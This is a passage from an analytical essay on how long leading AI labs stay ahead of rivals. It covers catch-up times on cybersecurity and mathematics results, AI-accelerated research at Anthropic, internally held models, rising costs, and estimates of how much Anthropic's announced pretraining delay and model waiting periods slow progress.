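It is harder to say when Google caught up. When it launched Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, it reported better results on cybersecurity tests and offered the model first to a small group that included security organisations. If Carbon was as good as Mythos Preview, Google took a little under seven months to catch up, but no known score on a shared test settles whether it was.

In June, Anthropic also released a modestly better model, Mythos 5, so OpenAI and Google had to match a stronger model than Mythos Preview to catch up. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 per cent of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best ordinary model that spring, in 16.6 per cent.

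Weak competition can't explain this lead, because OpenAI and Google are very strong rivals. Some of it must have been a capability advantage, though a fairly short one. Five months still gave Glasswing's members time to repair their software before anyone else had a comparable model. A less careful owner of the model could have used those months to break into that software.

### Problems that can be solved only once

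In 2026 the labs also began to work on famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, and each lab could choose which problems to try. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the model had already helped to solve some long-standing ones. In November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts considers the two big open problems in optimisation, including a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

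An Anthropic model refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Good methods take time that grows with the square of the list's length, and the hypothesis was that no method could be substantially faster. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a method with an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2. They had simplified and strengthened the model's proof. Anthropic had not released the model, so a ranking of public models would not have included it.

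Each of these results looks like a single-team lead, but nobody can measure how long rivals would have taken to catch up. Once one team has a proof, the others have little to gain by finishing theirs. If OpenAI had been a week away from refuting the 3SUM hypothesis when the first refutation appeared, outsiders would never have heard about it. In the mathematics olympiad, all the companies faced the same six problems, so everyone could see that OpenAI and DeepMind were level. If each had worked on three problems of its own choosing, each would have appeared to lead alone.

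This effect can be strong even between equally good labs. Suppose two such labs could each solve any of 50 famous problems, but each has time for only five and picks them at random. On average their choices will overlap by half a problem, and there is a 58 per cent chance that they won't overlap at all. In that case, each lab would have five discoveries that nobody else had made, although neither was ahead.

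Real labs know the same lists of famous problems, so they probably overlap more often than if they picked at random. The overlap would still not be visible, because the lab that comes second usually has nothing to announce.

Outsiders could learn more by giving a problem one lab has solved to another lab's model. That model's training would need to have ended before the proof appeared, since a newer model may have learned the answer. The testers would also need to spend about as much on computing as the winning lab did, and avoid hinting at whether the conjecture was true. Nobody is known to have done this for the 3SUM or Hirsch results. Without such tests, a list of which lab solved which problem reflects the labs' choices as well as their abilities.

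### Two labs with the same kind of discovery

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. Unusually, the lab that came second, if either did, also told the public. Neither lab had published a method for the other to copy, so the two findings are better evidence that the labs are close than any single proof would be.

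Outsiders can't tell how close the two companies are, because neither named the algorithms and both are keeping their methods secret. They may have found the same weakness, or one may have found something much harder than the other did. They also coordinated the announcement, so the shared date doesn't show when each made its discovery. One company could have made its discovery months earlier and kept quiet while it warned the government, and the other could have caught up during the wait. To work out how long catching up took, outsiders would need to know what each model found and the date it first found it.

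## How a large lead could still arise in general-purpose AI

The leading companies' models are close today, but that may change. The likelihood of a large lead depends partly on how technologies usually develop as they become important, a question Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in 2021.

### Innovations and industries

Christiano distinguishes innovations from industries. A few people can produce an innovation, such as the first working prototype of a machine, and it may be far better than earlier attempts. But it usually has little effect at first, because it is unreliable, expensive or limited to very few uses. As it improves, it attracts money and people and gradually becomes an industry that advances in many small steps. He therefore thinks large jumps, already uncommon, become much rarer as a technology becomes more important.

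He thought AI had already gone through much of this process. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, was a prototype that suddenly changed many people's views of neural networks. By 2021, a typical new idea helped about as much as making the model modestly larger, and companies were raising tens of billions of dollars. He expected AI to develop as computers, cars and solar panels had.

Yudkowsky answered that one could just as well compare AI to the Wright brothers' Flyer or the atomic bomb. Some inventions do almost nothing until they cross a threshold. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was very close to doing so but produced no useful power. Similarly, he argued, having 95 per cent of the technology for an artificial organism that copies itself would not bring even 10 per cent of the impact. He also pointed to human evolution, since fairly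 few genetic changes separate people from chimpanzees, but only people build nuclear plants.

Christiano answered the argument from evolution by saying that chimpanzees had not been selected for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make every version of an AI system useful. Yudkowsky thought this showed that AI might develop differently, but not that it would develop smoothly.

On the Wright Flyer, Christiano said that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, which was also why so few people were working on them in 1903, and that building them became an industry along the way. He accepted that the atomic bomb was a harder case and called it the outer limit of what he found plausible, but he pointed to the scale of the Manhattan Project. He thought that if the project had taken a few more years and cost a few tens of billions of dollars more, the bomb would still have been a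 significant improvement in destruction per dollar, but not an absurdly large one.

AI companies now spend on that scale. Alphabet's capital spending in a single quarter exceeds the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole Manhattan Project. So Christiano's limiting case no longer requires a government at war. But several competitors can now afford such sums.

### A new method from a small group

A large lead might come from a method that almost nobody is working on. The critic who asked where one field ends and another begins called this method Technology X. Large companies would not be serious rivals to the small group that developed it, however much they had invested in ordinary AI.

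The critic gave some reasons to think this is more likely in AI than elsewhere. The distance from an idea to a working product is shorter in software than in most industries, because computers and operating systems already handle many details. It may be shorter still for a dangerous AI system, which could do harm without a convenient interface or any connection to a customer's other software. Another participant expected the first transformative AI to resemble a surprise hit from a small games studio more than a big-budget title, but noted that much of the economy doesn't work that way. Start-ups building driverless cars, for instance, competed largely on raising money for engineers and hardware.

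Christiano replied, as he had about field boundaries, that newcomers usually start out worse and attract investment before they overtake. Observers can then watch two fairly smooth curves approach each other.

The time available to notice is

warning time = newcomer's initial shortfall ÷ (newcomer's yearly progress − old technology's yearly progress)

Suppose the old technology scores 100 and gains 10 points a year, while Technology X starts at 40 and gains 30. Technology X overtakes the old one after three years. Rivals who need a year to copy it have plenty of time if its developers publish their early results. If the developers publish nothing for the first two and a half years, rivals have only six months to copy it before it overtakes. And if Technology X gains 190 points a year, it overtakes after four months, so rivals have too little time even if its developers publish everything.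 Christiano's reply is convincing for technologies that take years to mature, but less so for one that its developers can hide or improve very quickly.

Another participant thought outsiders could see at least three years ahead that Technology X would win. The critic accepted that AI would be fairly predictable over the next year, but would not have been very surprised if a Technology X appeared within ten years. Christiano thought AI might well look quite different within 20 years, though probably not within five. Those five years have passed, and the leading models are still recognisable descendants of the language models of 2021. Companies did find important new ways to train them, but in each era that Cloutier and colleagues studied, the other labs worked out what the first lab had done and caught up.

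### AI that speeds up its maker's research

A leader could also widen its lead without a secret method if its models helped it build better ones. Each model would speed up work on the next, and a rival with weaker models would get less help.

The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or three times.

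Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

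METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year. But most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

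Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. If Anthropic is right, it has some of the unpublished know-how that can protect a lead.

#### How much faster the researchers must be working

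In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must make a company's researchers much more than twice as fast to double the company's progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more from the same computing power. If each source contributes half of the progress and the growth in computing power stays the same, research has to contribute three times as much as before to double total progress (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If computing power contributes only a third, research has to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

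Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. With the same computing power, doubling output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they had ten days for each calendar day. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

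Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this through hiring, no matter how many people it hired. So if only one company had models this useful for research, even a very rich rival might be unable to catch up by spending more.

#### A three-month lead at double speed

An example with invented numbers shows what this could do to a small lead. Suppose a leader is three months ahead, meaning that its rivals would need three months at the old speed to reach its present level. If the leader now progresses at s times the old speed and its rivals continue as before, then

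gap after t months = 3 + (s − 1) × t

The gap is measured in months of progress at the old speed, so the time rivals need to close it also depends on how fast they are progressing by then.

| Who speeds up | Gap after one year | Time rivals need to reach the leader's level at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months of old progress | 3 months |
| Leader to 1.3 times the old speed | 6.6 months | 6.6 months |
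| Leader to twice the old speed | 15 months | 15 months |
| Leader to twice the old speed, rivals to the same speed six months later | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| Everyone to twice the old speed at once | 3 months | 1.5 months |

Faster AI research can lengthen or shorten a lead, depending on how evenly the speed-up spreads. If only the leader doubles its speed, a three-month lead grows to 15 months after one year and 27 months after two, or 51 if the leader's speed doubles again at the start of the second year. If every team doubles its speed, the catch-up time falls by half.

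The example also leaves out some advantages that followers have. The leader has to find new ideas itself, which gets harder as the easy ones run out, while its rivals can copy some of what it has found. Engineers at other companies can also use the leader's models once they are on sale, as far as its terms allow.

#### Whether rivals are speeding up too

OpenAI seems to be moving faster as well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

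The sudden fall may have little to do with AI helping researchers. A forum user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to train substantially larger models for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. The fall could largely be the result of a backlog of ordinary human work, in which case it would not continue at the same pace.

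The fall in loss also hasn't produced an equally sudden change in what the models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no such break in trend. One possible explanation, which METR offers only as a hypothesis, is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs.

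Anthropic has responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows that its models' loss has been falling too. But loss depends on the text used to measure it, and OpenAI used code from its own codebase. Outsiders can't compare the two companies' loss levels unless both use the same text.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI-driven research was starting to speed up progress across the industry. The rankings of public models are consistent with that. If Anthropic alone had progressed twice as fast since October 2025, it would have gained about a year of ordinary progress on its competitors. It would have needed some of that gain to catch up with Google, which was ahead early in 2026, but the rest should have produced a wide gap. Instead, first place changed hands twice in the three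 weeks after 27 October. Either the others had sped up too, or any wide gap was between models that the public could not test.

### Strong models kept inside the company

A company can use its best model for its own research without selling it. Rivals then cannot study the model's answers, and outside testers may see a close race even when the leader is well ahead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the case for acceleration at Anthropic depends on unreleased models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The public models alone could reasonably be explained by a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models don't fit that explanation. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's very rough estimate that companies use something like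 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as outsiders do. Even a company whose model is no better than its rival's could get much more research out of it by running more copies.

A company can have a substantial lead that outsiders don't see if it holds its models back for longer than its competitor does. When both are progressing at twice the old speed, a hidden lead of three months equals six months of progress at the old speed.

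The available data, however, give little sign of a gap that large. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user examined METR's graph and found two unreleased Anthropic models with the same dates as public ones. Their scores differ from the public models' by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. The user assumes that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model, so the comparison gives little evidence of how far ahead a separate internal model might be.

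Other companies also have unreleased models. The loss record OpenAI published, for example, includes an internal model. Unreleased models therefore give a company a hidden lead only if they are better than its competitors' or it uses them more effectively.

Keeping a model private also costs money. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for computing power, which produces better models, which bring in more revenue. A company that doesn't sell its best model gives up some of that revenue, and its customers may move to a rival. It would accept this only if the model was more valuable in its own laboratory than on the market, or too dangerous to sell. Either case could become more common. If AI models become good enough at research, a few months of exclusive use might be worth more than the lost sales.

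Outsiders could find out more if companies let them. Amodei proposes that every leading developer give independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, and has committed Anthropic to doing so. METR's assessment suggests that these evaluators would probably know about a hidden lead but might not be able to publish the evidence.

### Costs that rise faster than the rewards

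One company could also end up alone because the others can no longer afford to compete. In the contest model used earlier, the number of teams that enter is about the square root of the ratio of the prize to the entry cost. That number stays the same if both rise by the same factor, but some teams have to leave if the entry cost rises faster than the prize.

At its third-quarter rate, Alphabet would spend about $206 billion a year on capital investments. Not all of that pays for AI models, but $200 billion is a convenient figure for the cost of staying at the frontier. The prizes below are invented.

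| Entry cost | Prize | Teams that enter |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $5 trillion | 5 |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 3 |
| $3 trillion | $10 trillion | 1 |

In the second row, the prize is twice as large, but entry costs five times as much and the number of equal teams has fallen from five to three. In the simple model of catch-up times, that fall doubles the time the winner can expect to be alone, because it has two rivals instead of four. Once entry costs more than a quarter of the prize, only one company remains, because two equal teams would both expect to lose money.

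Even Alphabet's free cash flow was negative that quarter, so costs can't keep rising at this rate unless revenue rises too or investors cover the difference. This gives an advantage to companies whose revenue is growing fast. Todd estimates that in early 2026 OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If that difference lasted, Anthropic could soon outspend OpenAI by a wide margin. But tenfold growth is unlikely to last, because it would make a company a thousand times as large in three years.

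Competition from cheap open models makes the effect of rising costs harder to predict. Todd notes that this competition keeps prices below what the work is worth to customers. That reduces the profit from leading and could drive some companies out of the frontier. But open models can hold down prices only if they are good enough to replace the leader's. As long as followers can produce such models at much lower cost, the leader may have few rivals at the frontier without being far ahead.

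An industry that shrinks from five companies to three will probably lose its poorest and least determined competitors, so the catch-up time should rise by less than the simple model predicts. Rising costs would produce a large lead mainly if they left only one company, or if they left two and one of them then had an accident, as Cruise did in driverless taxis.

### How much room a lead gives for caution

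A developer that wants more time to make its models safe can slow down by itself, but if it slows for longer than its lead lasts, a rival will overtake it. The rival will then decide how carefully to build the most capable model. How long the developer can wait depends on the size of its lead and its rivals' speed. In the earlier example, a lead of three months' progress lasts three months if rivals move at the old speed and six and a half weeks if they move twice as fast.

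*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post, quotes Anthropic's announcement of such a delay. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve the model's alignment (how well it pursues what its developers intend) and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The announcement came in an essay that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as the second part of Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

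The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the six-week delay's effect on safety in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland says this is probably a slight underestimate.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic delays one training run but continues the rest of its research. During those six weeks, researchers can still run experiments and use existing models to help them. A run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November, which makes up for most of the lost time. Stopping all research for six weeks would have a far larger effect. The estimate also depends on the group's model of how quickly AI will automate research, which nobody can yet test properly.

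It also assumes that the delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that using a public announcement as cover for this would risk an insider exposing it.

A delay can therefore hurt Anthropic's competitive position while doing little to postpone dangerous AI capabilities. If a new model arrives six weeks late, the company could lose customers and first place, even if the industry reaches those capabilities only two or three days later than it otherwise would have.

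Anthropic is also trying a waiting period, in which it will not use a new frontier model to develop better ones for the first 14 days. Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days as a rule for the industry. Lifland and, separately, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

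| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
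| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) |

A two-week wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because the company repeats it with every new model and can't use that model for research in the meantime. But Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If only one company waited, its rivals could also gain on it with every new model.

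This is why many people in the industry want companies to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a joint slowdown possible. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the pressure with invented odds. If a developer thinks that rapid progress has an 80 per cent chance of going well in its own hands and 60 per cent in anyone else's, stopping alone seems worse than continuing, even though the developer considers both risks very high.

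A leader may have somewhat more time than its measured lead suggests, because some followers depend on it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train their models partly on the answers of American models and could steal American methods. Suppose a follower gets a third of its progress this way. If the leader stops and the follower has already copied everything it can, the follower slows to two thirds of its former speed and needs four and a half months to close a three-month gap. A follower that still had plenty left to copy would not slow down at first.

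Amodei hopes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If the competitors are as close as Amodei says, no American company leads by enough to gain even two years by slowing down alone.
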